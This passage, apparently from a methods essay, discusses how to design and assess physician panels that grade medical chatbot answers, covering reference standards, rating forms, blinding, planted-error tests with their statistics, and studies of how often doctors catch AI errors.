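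Mixing specialists and trainees matters because graders with the same background tend to miss the same errors. If each grader misses 40% of serious errors, and the misses are independent, all four graders in a group will miss only about 3% of the errors. But suppose a quarter of the errors are invisible to everyone with a given background, and each grader independently misses a fifth of the rest. Each grader still misses 40%, but 25% of the errors now get past all four graders if they share a background. With two specialists and two trainees, that share falls to about 8% if the two groups' blind spots are unrelated. Real blind spots will overlap somewhat, so the true benefit is smaller, but in this example adding more graders with the same background can never reduce the share below 25%.

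Extra readers also raise more false alarms. If four graders each wrongly flag 10% of sound answers, independently of one another, at least one of them will flag 34% of those answers. Someone should therefore check an answer with a single flag before rejecting it. The organiser also should not let an average score override the flag. In the Hong Kong tuberculosis case, the average of all six graders was 3.5, which makes a potentially fatal omission look like a mild fault.

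A specialist grader has to specialize in the subject of the question. The graduate students in the Moses experiments caught more errors in their own subject than in another, and even a distinguished cardiologist is not a specialist in tuberculosis. It is also sensible to recruit specialists from more than one hospital, and to include at least one who finished training within the last ten years, because colleagues who trained together may share habits as well as knowledge.

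Students and lay people should not judge whether medical advice is correct. The Polish students and the lay people who marked answers to patients' questions both tended to give favourable marks without the knowledge to justify them. If the answers are for patients, though, a separate lay panel can judge whether people understand them.

Job titles are only a substitute for knowing how well each person catches errors. An organiser who has tested candidates on answers with known faults should choose graders by their results, even if that leaves a professor off the panel.

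## Setting the correct answer, the rating form and the reading conditions

A well-chosen panel will still produce poor evidence if the correct answers haven't been settled or the questions on the form are vague. The Hong Kong graders had no reference answers, and they rated the danger of 160 answers, each 500 words long, by choosing one of five labels. The organiser has to settle the correct answers and the form before grading starts, because later analysis can adjust for strict and lenient graders but can't recover judgements they never made.

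### Fix the correct answer before anyone marks

A reference standard can come from a guideline, from what later happened to the patient, or from a panel of doctors who agree on what should be done.

A guideline is the easiest basis for a correct answer to defend, since anyone can look it up. Miao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis*, had five senior gynaecologists mark 305 chatbot answers about a common vaginal condition. The researchers finished searching the evidence the day before they began collecting answers. For each question they listed the points a good answer should contain, the warnings it should give and the ways it might mislead. Official guidance overruled individual studies, and where guidelines disagreed, an answer had to acknowledge this in some form to earn full credit.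 This works well for common questions from patients, but few guidelines cover cases such as a patient with an implanted heart pump and an infected thigh muscle.

Later outcomes are a good check on diagnoses, which is why radiologists can use biopsies to check their readings. They work less well for treatment advice, because patients sometimes recover despite being treated badly. If the patient in case 11 turned out not to have tuberculosis, the chatbot's plan would look acceptable, even though it was dangerous given what the doctors knew when they asked for help.

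For complicated cases, that leaves a panel. Its members should not also be the graders, and a study of head injuries shows why. Yigit, Kaynak and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted decision-making in mild traumatic brain injury*, asked GPT-4 what it thought about 17 published cases. Four emergency specialists, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the answers, marked them from 1 to 7. They also named any critical error, meaning a mistake or omission that could lead to death or serious illness, and found one in five of the 17 answers:

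| Quality | Five answers with a critical error | Twelve answers without one | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific adequacy | 4.15 | 6.31 | below 0.001 |
| Satisfaction | 4.00 | 6.31 | below 0.001 |
| Ease of understanding | 6.05 | 6.47 | 0.133 |

The specialists themselves decided which answers were dangerous. A doctor who notices a fatal mistake will report it and also take off marks, so the gap of more than two points mainly shows that the doctors were consistent. If all four missed an error, the answer would have stayed in the "without" column with a high mark. The table therefore doesn't show that the specialists were good at penalising dangerous answers, since specialists who overlooked most of the errors could have produced the same results.

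The result for ease of understanding is less circular, since a doctor who spots a dangerous error has no particular reason to call the text hard to read. It fits the worry that flawed answers read well. With only five flawed answers, though, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.15 of a point in their favour to a full point against them. (The article's text gives different averages from its table, but a t-test on the table's figures reproduces the published p-value, so those are probably the right ones.)

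Yigit and colleagues could have used a better standard, because their cases came from published reports. Before any specialist read an answer, they could have listed the steps that each report showed to be essential. In one case, a toddler gradually lost the use of an arm after a short fall. GPT-4 suggested a fracture, a dislocation or a nerve injury, but the child had had a stroke.

Agreeing on criteria beforehand removes only part of the circularity. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, a panel agreed on its safety criteria and then scored the answers itself. Setting the criteria first stops graders from changing them to suit an answer they like. But if none of the graders knew about a danger, both the criteria and the scores would still miss it.

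### How NOHARM builds its standard

NOHARM, a medical safety benchmark, avoids this circularity by having physicians judge possible actions instead of finished answers. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) chose 100 cases across ten specialties from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. Specialists from different institutions reviewed each case and its recommended plan, and all of them had to approve both. In 61% of cases, they made small changes or added missing details.

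The researchers then asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions on every case and merged the 17,278 results into 4,249 distinct actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings:

| Rating | Meaning | Error, if the chatbot gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
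| 9, 8 or 7 | The doctor should do this | Omission, with severe (9), moderate (8) or mild (7) harm |
| 6, 5 or 4 | Uncertain | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The doctor should not do this | Commission, with mild (3), moderate (2) or severe (1) harm |

This method removes two of the likely reasons why experts miss errors. The physicians rate a bare action with no prose around it, so good writing can't reassure them. They also record that a step is essential before anyone checks whether a chatbot recommended it, so they can't mentally fill in a missing step while reading an answer. Checking the answers against the list is then a matching task, which the researchers gave to a language model.

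Severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the AI system, and more than 80% of them were omissions. This makes the two Hong Kong cases in which specialists overlooked a missing treatment look more important. If most severe errors are omissions, a panel that notices only wrong recommendations will miss most of them.

The standard has weak points. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it counts as moderate. If each physician would give a truly vital step a 9 four times out of five, all three would do so only about half the time. Wu and colleagues chose this rule because judgements of severe harm are noisy, and it makes their count of severe errors cautious. They also report that the physicians' ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate. That figure excludes the uncertain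 actions, where more disagreement is likely. Language models drafted the list of actions, so it could be missing a step that none of them proposed.

Most organisers can't collect 12,747 ratings, but they can ask two or three doctors who won't be grading to list, for each case, the steps an answer must include and those it must not.

### Replace impressions with items that a grader can check

A peer reviewer of the paper by Chiu and colleagues asked what "insufficiently verified facts" and "incoherence" meant. The question was fair, because the form gave each point on the scale a label but no description of which answers should receive it.

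The harm item has a more serious gap, because its definition doesn't mention omissions. Chiu and Chung wrote that harm included inappropriate tests, harmful treatments and incorrect management due to misreadings or inventions. Missing information fitted more naturally under comprehensiveness, so a specialist could have taken marks off the tuberculosis answer there and still called it harmless. The article reports only the harm marks for that case. The trainees used the same definition and did mark the answer down for harm, so the definition's ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

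An organiser can test a form for this fault by using it to rate an answer that recommends nothing. Such an answer contains no harmful treatment, so it might well count as harmless under the Hong Kong definition. The NOHARM researchers ran such a test and found that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than for any AI system they evaluated.

A better form has separate items for different kinds of fault:

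- **Contradiction with the case.** The grader goes through the answer claim by claim and marks each one as supported by the case file, contradicted by it or not covered. This would expose the liver failure answer in case 37, which treated signs of past infections as current ones.
- **Omission.** The grader checks each essential step on the reference list. Miao and colleagues gave two points for a complete and accurate element, one for a vague or partial one and none for one that was missing or wrong. They then divided the total by the maximum possible.
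- **Harm.** The item has to say whether anyone will correct the advice before it reaches the patient.

Checking answers claim by claim takes a lot of work. If each answer contains 30 claims, 160 answers contain 4,800. It makes sense to check only the claims that would change the diagnosis or treatment, and to leave simple comparisons with the case file to non-specialists.

The percentage that Miao and colleagues calculated also needs a separate safety rating beside it, because an answer that fully covers five of six elements scores 83% even if the sixth was the warning to go to hospital. They therefore asked separately whether each answer was unsafe, and the panel classed 31 of the 305 answers as unsafe or potentially unsafe. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark devoted to omissions, likewise scores the harm they cause separately, from 0 to 4. In one scenario GPT-5.2 scored 4 and four of the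 other five models scored 1, a difference that a single mark for overall quality could easily have hidden.

NOHARM rates harm on the assumption that a doctor applies the advice directly. Its automatic grader often counts a step as omitted if the answer only implies it. Wu and colleagues concede that some of these errors may be the fault of a clinician who follows a plan blindly. The assumption is strict but explicit, whereas the Hong Kong form left each grader to choose their own. If the organiser also wants to estimate harm in practice, the form should include a second item for it.

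### The tuberculosis answer on a better form

Four items could replace the single harm mark for Chiu and colleagues' case 11, in which the chatbot proposed three similar antibiotics and nothing for tuberculosis:

| | Item | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the answer name tuberculosis of the nervous system as a possible cause? | No |
| 2 | Does the plan start treatment for tuberculosis, or give a reason to wait? | No |
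| 3 | Does each recommended drug fit the findings and add something to the others? | No |
| 4 | If the ward follows this plan exactly and nobody adds anything, what is the worst likely harm: none, temporary, lasting or death? | Death |

The organiser also fixes a scoring rule in advance. Item 4 gives a mark of 5 for no harm, 3 for temporary harm, 2 for lasting harm and 1 for death, but the mark can't exceed 2 if the response to item 1 or 2 is "no". Three imaginary graders show what happens:

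| Grader | Old mark | Items 1, 2 and 3 | Item 4 | New mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: saw the omission but expects a colleague to fix it | 5 | No, no, no | Temporary | 2 |
| Fills the gap: believes the answer covered tuberculosis | 5 | Yes, yes, no | Temporary | 3, corrected to 2 |
| Strict: saw the omission and fears the worst | 2 | No, no, no | Death | 1 |

The lenient grader's mark falls from 5 to 2, even though the grader is as lenient as before, because items 1 and 2 are about what is on the page and leave little room for generosity. Leniency still affects item 4, but the rule limits its effect. The gap between the lenient and the strict grader shrinks from three points to one.

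The new form also makes it possible to distinguish two graders who both gave a 5 on the old form, one out of leniency and the other by mistake. The second grader's mistake can now be detected, because that grader answered "yes" to a question that anyone can check by searching the answer for the word "tuberculosis".

The one large drawback of these items is that they show the grader what to look for. That is fine for measuring how good the chatbot is, but it makes it impossible to learn whether doctors would have noticed the omission unaided. To find that out, graders should first complete an open item, the same for every case, in which they name the most dangerous condition that the findings make plausible and copy out the sentence in which the answer deals with it. A grader who has filled the gap mentally will find no sentence to copy. The specific items can follow once the grader has submitted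 this one.

### Decide what graders know about the source

Doctors may mark an answer differently if they know that a machine wrote it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that patients had posted on a telemedicine site, each with a doctor's reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Three physicians marked all the answers knowing who had written them. Six others marked them without knowing, each reading either the doctor's or the AI's answer to a given question. Every answer thus received three ratings in each condition, with a possible total from 3 to 9:

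| | Source hidden | Source known |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of doctors' answers | 8.24 | 8.12 |
| Accuracy of AI answers | 8.11 | 7.00 |
| Completeness of doctors' answers | 7.43 | 7.29 |
| Completeness of AI answers | 7.23 | 6.29 |

Physicians who did not know the source rated the AI about as accurate as the doctors. Those who knew rated it more than a point lower. They were hardly any stricter with the doctors' answers, so general strictness doesn't explain the drop. However, each condition used different physicians, and only three knew the source. Those three may simply have disliked GPT-3's way of answering. They had also rated the AI's answers in an earlier round, before they saw the doctors'.

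These totals could mean either that the blinded physicians overlooked real faults or that the unblinded physicians faulted sound answers because a machine had written them. Telling these explanations apart would require an independent standard of accuracy, which the study lacks. Its labels of "high" and "low" accuracy came from four physicians, including the three in the table, who all knew that they were reading AI text.

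The low-accuracy label is also harsher than it sounds. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" for accuracy was labeled low, although no physician had called it inaccurate. "Maybe" covered information that was open to debate or depended on the situation. So the 44% of AI answers labeled low is not an error rate. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, MIT Media Lab's later summary of the project, relies on the same labels when it warns that the public trusts inaccurate advice.

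An organiser could separate prejudice from missed errors by giving doctors a mix of answers known to be flawed or sound, each randomly labelled as the work of a colleague or an AI. Suppose the doctors flag 50% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones under the colleague label, and 70% of flawed answers and 22% of sound ones under the AI label. Their sensitivity to errors (d') is about 1.3 under both labels, so the AI label has only made them readier to object. If they instead flagged 70% of flawed answers and only 10% of sound ones under the AI label, d' would rise to 1.8, and the label would have made them better at telling flawed answers from sound ones.

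In Hong Kong, all six graders read only chatbot answers, so differences in what they knew about the source can't explain the gap between specialists and trainees. The gap could still arise if the trainees trusted chatbots less than the specialists did.

Whether to tell graders which answers came from AI depends on the purpose of the study. Graders should not know if they are comparing AI answers with human ones, but doctors in a test of clinical review should, because they will know at work.

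*Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of advice on bone stress injuries, describes hiding the source of answers by removing the chatbots' typical opening and closing phrases and their reference lists. However, graders who can't see the references can't notice that one is invented. Miao and colleagues decided against such editing because they could not remove every clue without changing the answers they wanted to judge, but unedited answers can reveal their source. With either approach, it is worth asking graders afterwards to guess the source, because a disguise can fail, as it did in the German study of drug advice.

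### Arrange the reading

Each grader should get the answers in a different random order. The Hong Kong researchers randomised the order, but every grader still read four answers to each case. A doctor who has just read one chatbot's remarks on tuberculosis may notice that the next chatbot left the disease out, or may remember the remarks and credit them to the wrong answer. Spreading the answers to a case over different days reduces both effects. Giving each grader only one answer per case, as Shekar and colleagues did with their blinded physicians, removes them.

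**Session length.** At 200 words a minute, the 82,000 words of chatbot text in the Hong Kong study take almost seven hours to read, without the case files or any checking. At ten minutes per answer, grading them all takes 27 hours. Sessions of about an hour, with six answers each, seem a sensible limit, though this is a judgement, not an experimental result. Each grader should see a few answers twice, once early and once late, to show whether their standards have drifted.

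Before seeing any AI text, the grader should write down the likely diagnosis and the most important steps. In the skin diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues, people resisted wrong advice better when they had decided for themselves first. This adds little work because a grader needs only one plan per case, which in Hong Kong would have meant 40 plans instead of 160. The plan helps the grader compare answers, but it must not become the reference standard. In a randomised experiment with 101 generalist physicians on NOHARM cases, those with AI help often left out useful recommendations the AI had given them, and they scored lower than many AI systems alone.

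Graders should calibrate by marking practice answers that won't count, then comparing their marks with the reference standard. Chiu and colleagues gave their graders written instructions, sample answers and a brief orientation. Miao and colleagues went further, with worked examples and a trial round of 25 answers to five questions that they left out of the analysis. The practice set should include sound answers as well as flawed ones, or graders will learn to flag everything. Comparing graders only with one another is risky, because a confident senior doctor can then teach the whole panel to ignore omissions.

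After calibration, graders should submit their marks before they discuss any answer. Miao and colleagues locked the individual ratings, then had the five gynaecologists discuss every disagreement until they all agreed. The researchers also repeated the analysis with the median of the locked ratings and found that the discussion had not changed the overall conclusions.

Mistakes in the set-up often leave traces in the marks:

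| Mistake | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Graders define the correct answers | They seem to catch almost every error, but an outside reader finds more among the "sound" answers |
| The guideline is too narrow for the cases | Specialists reject the standard more often than trainees do, and give similar reasons |
| The form asks for overall impressions | Marks for different qualities, even clarity and accuracy, rise and fall together |
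| The harm item ignores omissions | An empty answer scores "harmless" |
| The harm item doesn't say who might intervene | Graders who list the same faults give very different harm marks |
| Graders know which answers are AI-written | Sound AI answers lose as many marks as flawed ones |
| All graders read in the same order | Marks depend on an answer's position |
| Sessions are too long | Time per answer and the number of flags fall, and repeated answers get different marks |
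| Graders don't write their own plan | They catch wrong recommendations but miss omissions |
| Graders calibrate only against one another | Agreement improves, but known errors still get through |

### What QUEST and CHART cover

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) presents QUEST, a framework based on a review of 142 studies that can help with the planning. QUEST divides the work into planning, implementation and adjudication, and scoring and review. It also sorts 17 dimensions of quality under five principles, covering the information in an answer, the model's reasoning, its style, possible harm to patients and how far users can trust it.

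QUEST is a useful reminder of what to measure, but a team can follow it and still collect raters' impressions. For accuracy, Tam and colleagues list two methods: comparing answers with correct ones prepared by people, and rating them on a Likert scale. For comprehensiveness, they list only the scale. They list omission as a concept related to accuracy rather than as a separate dimension.

The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) concerns what researchers disclose. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of parents' questions about vitamin D, CHART stresses full reporting of the model, the prompts, the reference standard, the stored answers and any potentially harmful ones. *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items* applies CHART to a tool for comparing cancer guidelines, and its reporting also covers performance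 evaluation and human oversight.

Neither QUEST nor CHART protects an evaluation from the problem that appeared in Hong Kong. QUEST's dimensions describe the answers rather than the graders, and a reporting guideline can't make graders attentive. The bone stress injury study took its dimensions from QUEST and used five experts with at least 15 years of experience each. Miao and colleagues drew on CHART for their report, and their five graders had between 9 and 15 years of experience. Both panels were entirely senior, so neither study can show whether trainees would have marked the same answers lower.

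An organiser who uses these tools should therefore also report each grader's specialty and years since qualifying, the marks they gave, and the share of known errors they caught.

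## Planting errors to measure what reviewers catch

Measuring what share of errors a grader catches requires texts with known errors, and the surest way to get them is to plant the errors. The organiser copies some sound texts, puts one mistake into each copy, mixes the copies with unaltered texts, and counts the mistakes that graders find and the sound texts that they wrongly flag. A few dozen such texts would have shown whether the Hong Kong specialists missed errors or noticed them but forgave them.

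### Building the test

First, two doctors who won't be tested check a set of AI answers against the reference standard and correct any mistakes. Each answer is then paired with a copy that is identical except for one planted error. Half of the readers see the clean version of an answer and the other half see the flawed one. If readers flag the flawed version more often, the cause is either the planted error or chance.

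The errors should vary in type and severity, as in these examples:

| Type | Minor | Major |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Gives the wrong year for a guideline | Tells a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate daily instead of weekly |
| Contradiction with the record | Gives the patient's age as 62 instead of 63 | Recommends penicillin despite a recorded life-threatening allergy to it |
| Omission | Leaves out the date of a routine follow-up | Leaves out tuberculosis treatment when the findings suggest tuberculous meningitis |

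*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) defines a major error as one that could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. Doctors will not always agree on which errors qualify. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites a study whose evaluators agreed only moderately on an error's type and how dangerous it was. The organiser should therefore settle each error's severity before anyone takes the test.

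A planted error also has to be beyond dispute, and one way to ensure this is to break a written rule. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes how researchers put ten deliberate errors into each of five published papers by violating the official guidelines for reporting research. They chose papers old enough that the residents probably hadn't read them. For clinical advice, an organiser could write an answer that says the opposite of one line in a treatment guideline.

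Someone then has to check that the finished texts contain only the intended errors. For *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, ChatGPT drafted the cases and recommendations, including some wrong ones, and a physician confirmed that each recommendation was right or wrong as intended. Without this check, a reader who spots an accidental error in a text meant to be correct is scored as raising a false alarm.

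The planted errors should resemble the mix that AI systems produce, so they should include plenty of omissions. Asgari and colleagues had doctors compare 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, sentence by sentence. The doctors found 286 major omissions and 84 sentences with major invented content. The notes came from 18 different set-ups, some much worse than others, so these totals don't describe any one product. Most severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were also omissions.

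Deleting a sentence to plant an omission shortens the text and may leave a visible gap. Removing an unimportant sentence from the matching version without the error keeps the lengths equal.

A reader should get credit for a catch only after naming the planted error, not just for giving a low mark.

### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a grader catches 8 of 20 planted errors, or 40%. The grader's true catch rate, meaning the rate over a very large number of similar errors, could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, shows how different:

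[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of errors and z is 1.96. With p = 0.4 and n = 20, the square root is 0.12 and the formula becomes (0.496 ± 0.235) ÷ 1.192. The interval runs from 22% to 61%, so this grader might miss nearly four errors in five or fewer than two in five. More errors narrow it slowly:

| Errors caught | 95% confidence interval |
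|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| 8 of 20 | 22% to 61% |
| 20 of 50 | 28% to 54% |
| 40 of 100 | 31% to 50% |
| 80 of 200 | 33% to 47% |

Even a perfect 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of 84%.

Twenty planted errors are enough to identify a very weak grader. If one grader catches 16 and another catches 8, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02. But twenty errors are too few to distinguish a grader who catches 12 from one who catches 8, and far too few to compare how well one grader catches omissions versus wrong facts.

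A panel of four specialists and four trainees can do more. If each doctor reads 20 flawed and 20 clean texts, at ten minutes a text, the test takes each doctor nearly seven hours. Each group then produces 80 readings of flawed texts. If all of those readings were independent, the panel would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 22 percentage points between the two groups.

The 80 readings are not independent, because a doctor who is careful with one text tends to be careful with the others. The usual correction divides the number of readings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flawed texts per doctor and ρ (rho) is the correlation between one doctor's results on different texts. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 80 readings give only as much information as about 28 independent ones, and the smallest gap the panel could reliably detect grows to about 37 points. Recruiting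 more doctors would help much more than adding texts, as it would have in Hong Kong.

### What doctors catch in AI text

Researchers have run several experiments to measure how well doctors catch errors in AI-written medical text. Some planted the errors, while others used errors the AI had made on its own. In most, doctors missed more errors than they caught.

The lowest figure comes from a September 2026 study of junior clinicians in *npj Digital Medicine*. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that the clinicians caught 15.8% of the hallucinations (false or invented statements) in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, which is a bad sign for oversight that relies on readers to concentrate when it matters.

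Ashoo also reports that 13% of the clinicians caught no hallucinations. This could be luck rather than evidence of a distinct group who are especially bad at spotting errors. If every clinician saw twelve errors and had a 15.8% chance of catching each one, about 13% would catch none. If they saw only five each, about 42% would catch none. Ashoo gives no false alarm rate, so we can't calculate how well the clinicians told errors from correct statements.

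*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) gives both rates. In the study, 137 general practice trainees at four Chinese hospitals judged ChatGPT-4o's answers to medical examination questions. The errors were the chatbot's own. Senior doctors had found 87 flawed answers to 386 questions, of which 74 were wrong and 13 were right but had faulty explanations. Half of the items the trainees saw were flawed. The trainees worked in supervised groups so that they could not look anything up.

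The paper uses "hit" for accepting a correct answer, so its median hit rate of 86% doesn't measure how often the trainees caught errors. They flagged 26% of the flawed answers and 14% of the sound ones. These median rates imply a criterion (c) of about 0.86, and the paper reports an average sensitivity to errors (d') of 0.39. The trainees were lenient and poor at telling flawed answers from sound ones, much like the imaginary grader C.

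The researchers excluded five of the 142 questionnaires because they had "all correct answers". If this means five trainees approved everything, the exclusion removed the most trusting readers, though five people could not have changed the result much.

Fully trained doctors also miss many errors in AI answers. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply, and asked them to edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and that only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the problem in each flawed draft. That minimum is close to the average, so the four must have been about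 equally hard to catch, and one unusually obscure error can't explain the result.

Of the same physicians, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. Hospitals commonly use surveys like this to judge new tools, but here a survey would have given no warning.

Usefully, the researchers looked at what each physician sent, so they didn't need a form asking about errors. But a physician who noticed a small mistake and thought it harmless would count as having missed it.

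Doctors also have trouble spotting false research claims. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports a survey of 20 emergency and trauma physicians at four German hospitals. Each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5, two accurate and two containing claims that the researchers had deliberately made false. The physicians said they would act on the accurate abstracts in 31 of 40 readings and on the false ones in 23 of 40. They rated the accuracy of the accurate abstracts at 3.15 on average and the false ones at 2.88, a difference that chance could explain.

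If declining to act counts as a flag, the physicians flagged 43% of the false abstracts and 23% of the accurate ones, which gives a d' of 0.57. With 80 ratings, the standard error is about 0.3, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Some physicians may also have declined to act on an accurate abstract because a single abstract is a poor reason to change a treatment, which would be sensible but would count here as a false alarm.

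*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports the most encouraging result, from a trial at a children's emergency department where an AI system drafted the discharge documents for 58 of the 117 children in the analysis. The drafts contained 22 additions that nothing in the record supported and 22 abbreviations that the system had spelled out wrongly, none of them planted. Clinicians removed 18 of the additions (82%) but corrected only six of the abbreviations (27%). The confidence intervals are wide (61% to 93% and 13% to 48%) but do not overlap.

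A clinician who has just examined a child can easily notice an event that never happened. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it looks like the medical phrase the reader expects. Averaging the two rates would give 55%, which doesn't describe either kind of error well. None of the discrepancies in the physicians' final records was seriously consequential, so the clinicians may have focused on the mistakes that mattered. They edited 48 of the 58 drafts and still missed errors, so the number of edits is a poor measure of the errors left behind.

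| Source | Readers | Fully trained doctors? | Errors caught | Sound items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashoo | Junior clinicians | No | 15.8% | Not reported |
| *Integrating AI into clinical education* | 137 general practice trainees | No | 26% | 14% |
| PcMED Project | 20 primary care physicians | Yes | About 33% | Not reported |
| Yesil, on abstracts | 20 emergency and trauma physicians | Seniority not reported | 43% | 23% |
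| Yesil, on discharge documents | Clinicians in a children's emergency department | Seniority not reported | 82% of additions, 27% of abbreviations | Not reported |

The results in the table come from different texts, with different errors and definitions of a catch, and any of these differences could explain why more experienced doctors appear to catch more errors. None of the results compares senior and junior doctors on the same errors. The 15.8% for junior clinicians therefore neither confirms nor refutes the suspicion that specialists do worse, because specialists reading the same text might have caught 10% or 50%.

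### When the reader can't tell

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital training and so were poorly equipped to recognise a false text. They answered 25 examination questions with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* (Solan, 2026) reports that their accuracy was 21% with no explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one.

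Questions of this type usually have four or five options, so students without an explanation did about as well as chance. The trial is therefore a test of persuasion more than of error detection. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted. That option made up 64% of all answers, compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. Both correct and misleading explanations raised students' confidence, from 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale.

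Misleading explanations steered students strongly, while correct ones barely helped. This is odd, because if students simply believed what they read, correct explanations should have raised their scores a lot. The two sets of explanations probably differed in more than their truth, perhaps in how clearly they pointed to one option, so the result doesn't show that false explanations are generally more persuasive than true ones.

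Planted errors that look equally serious can differ greatly in how well they fool people. On the trial's questions with the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students given misleading explanations chose the promoted wrong answer, compared with 18% of students given none. On the questions with the least persuasive explanations, the figures were 42% and 23%. It therefore helps to test planted errors on a few readers first and to give every group the same ones.

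Researchers have also tested qualified doctors by inserting errors into AI advice. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes one such trial of 44 physicians with AI training. The trial scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning but did not count how many errors they caught.

### Journal reviewers did no better before AI

Medical journals were planting errors to test their own reviewers by the 1990s. In a trial published in 1998, Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number they found.

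Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) found similar results in a larger trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ* three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. The reviewers reported an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33% of the major errors. Some had received training between the papers, in person or from a self-taught package, but it had only a slight effect.

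These rates fall in the same range as most of those for AI text, so a doctor who misses two-thirds of the errors in a chatbot's drafts is not necessarily being swayed by the chatbot's prose. But the tasks are not equivalent. A research paper is much longer than a reply to a patient, each paper contained many errors, and a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw may see no point in listing seven more.

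Schroter and colleagues' results also offer evidence on whether reviewers who judge a flawed paper favourably are being lenient or have missed its errors. The flaw that reviewers mentioned most often was biased randomisation, which means that patients were assigned to treatments in a way that favoured one side. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. If the favourable reviewers had seen the flaw and forgiven it, most would presumably have asked the authors to discuss it. Many of them probably never noticed it.

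### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A planted error may be easier to find than a real one if the person who planted it made it obvious, or harder if they made it subtle. As a rough comparison, *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which journal reviewers identified only a fifth of the naturally occurring reporting deficiencies in a group of clinical trials. That is a little below the 25% to 33% for planted errors, though reporting deficiencies are often less serious than the flaws that researchers planted in the other studies.

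The two catch rates for the discharge documents were very different, so planted errors have no single level of difficulty to match. An organiser can come closest by planting errors that the AI system has actually made, with each type in roughly the proportion in which it occurs.

Collected errors are a biased sample because they include only those that somebody found. The 87 errors shown to the Chinese trainees were ones that senior doctors had recognised. Any that the senior doctors missed went into the test as sound answers or never entered it. The 87 are therefore probably somewhat easier to spot than the chatbot's errors as a whole. The rates that Asgari and colleagues report have a similar weakness. Two doctors read every sentence, but an invention that both missed would count as a correct sentence, so the published figure of 1.47% of sentences with inventions may be too low.

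Planted errors can help estimate how many natural errors reviewers have missed. If reviewers catch 40% of the planted errors and find ten natural ones in the same texts, the texts probably contain about 25 natural errors, 15 of which the reviewers missed. Software engineers have used this method to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. The estimate is rough because it assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find.

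Readers usually know when they are being tested, which could make them more careful. Godlee and colleagues checked for this by not telling one group of reviewers about the study, and found no significant difference between their groups. In another trial of journal reviewers, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans also found no apparent Hawthorne effect (a change in behaviour caused by being observed).

This is reassuring about journal reviewers, who write their reports at home and in their own time, but a doctor clearing a queue of drafts between appointments works under different conditions. Knowing about the test might make that doctor slow down, but knowing that no patient will receive the reply might make them speed up. The discharge trial involved real patients, and its clinicians still left 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations in place.

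### Rare errors are easier to miss

Most tests contain far more errors than ordinary work does. Half of the items were flawed in the studies of the Chinese trainees and the German physicians, and four of the 18 draft replies contained errors. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, only about one sentence in 155 contained a major fabrication.

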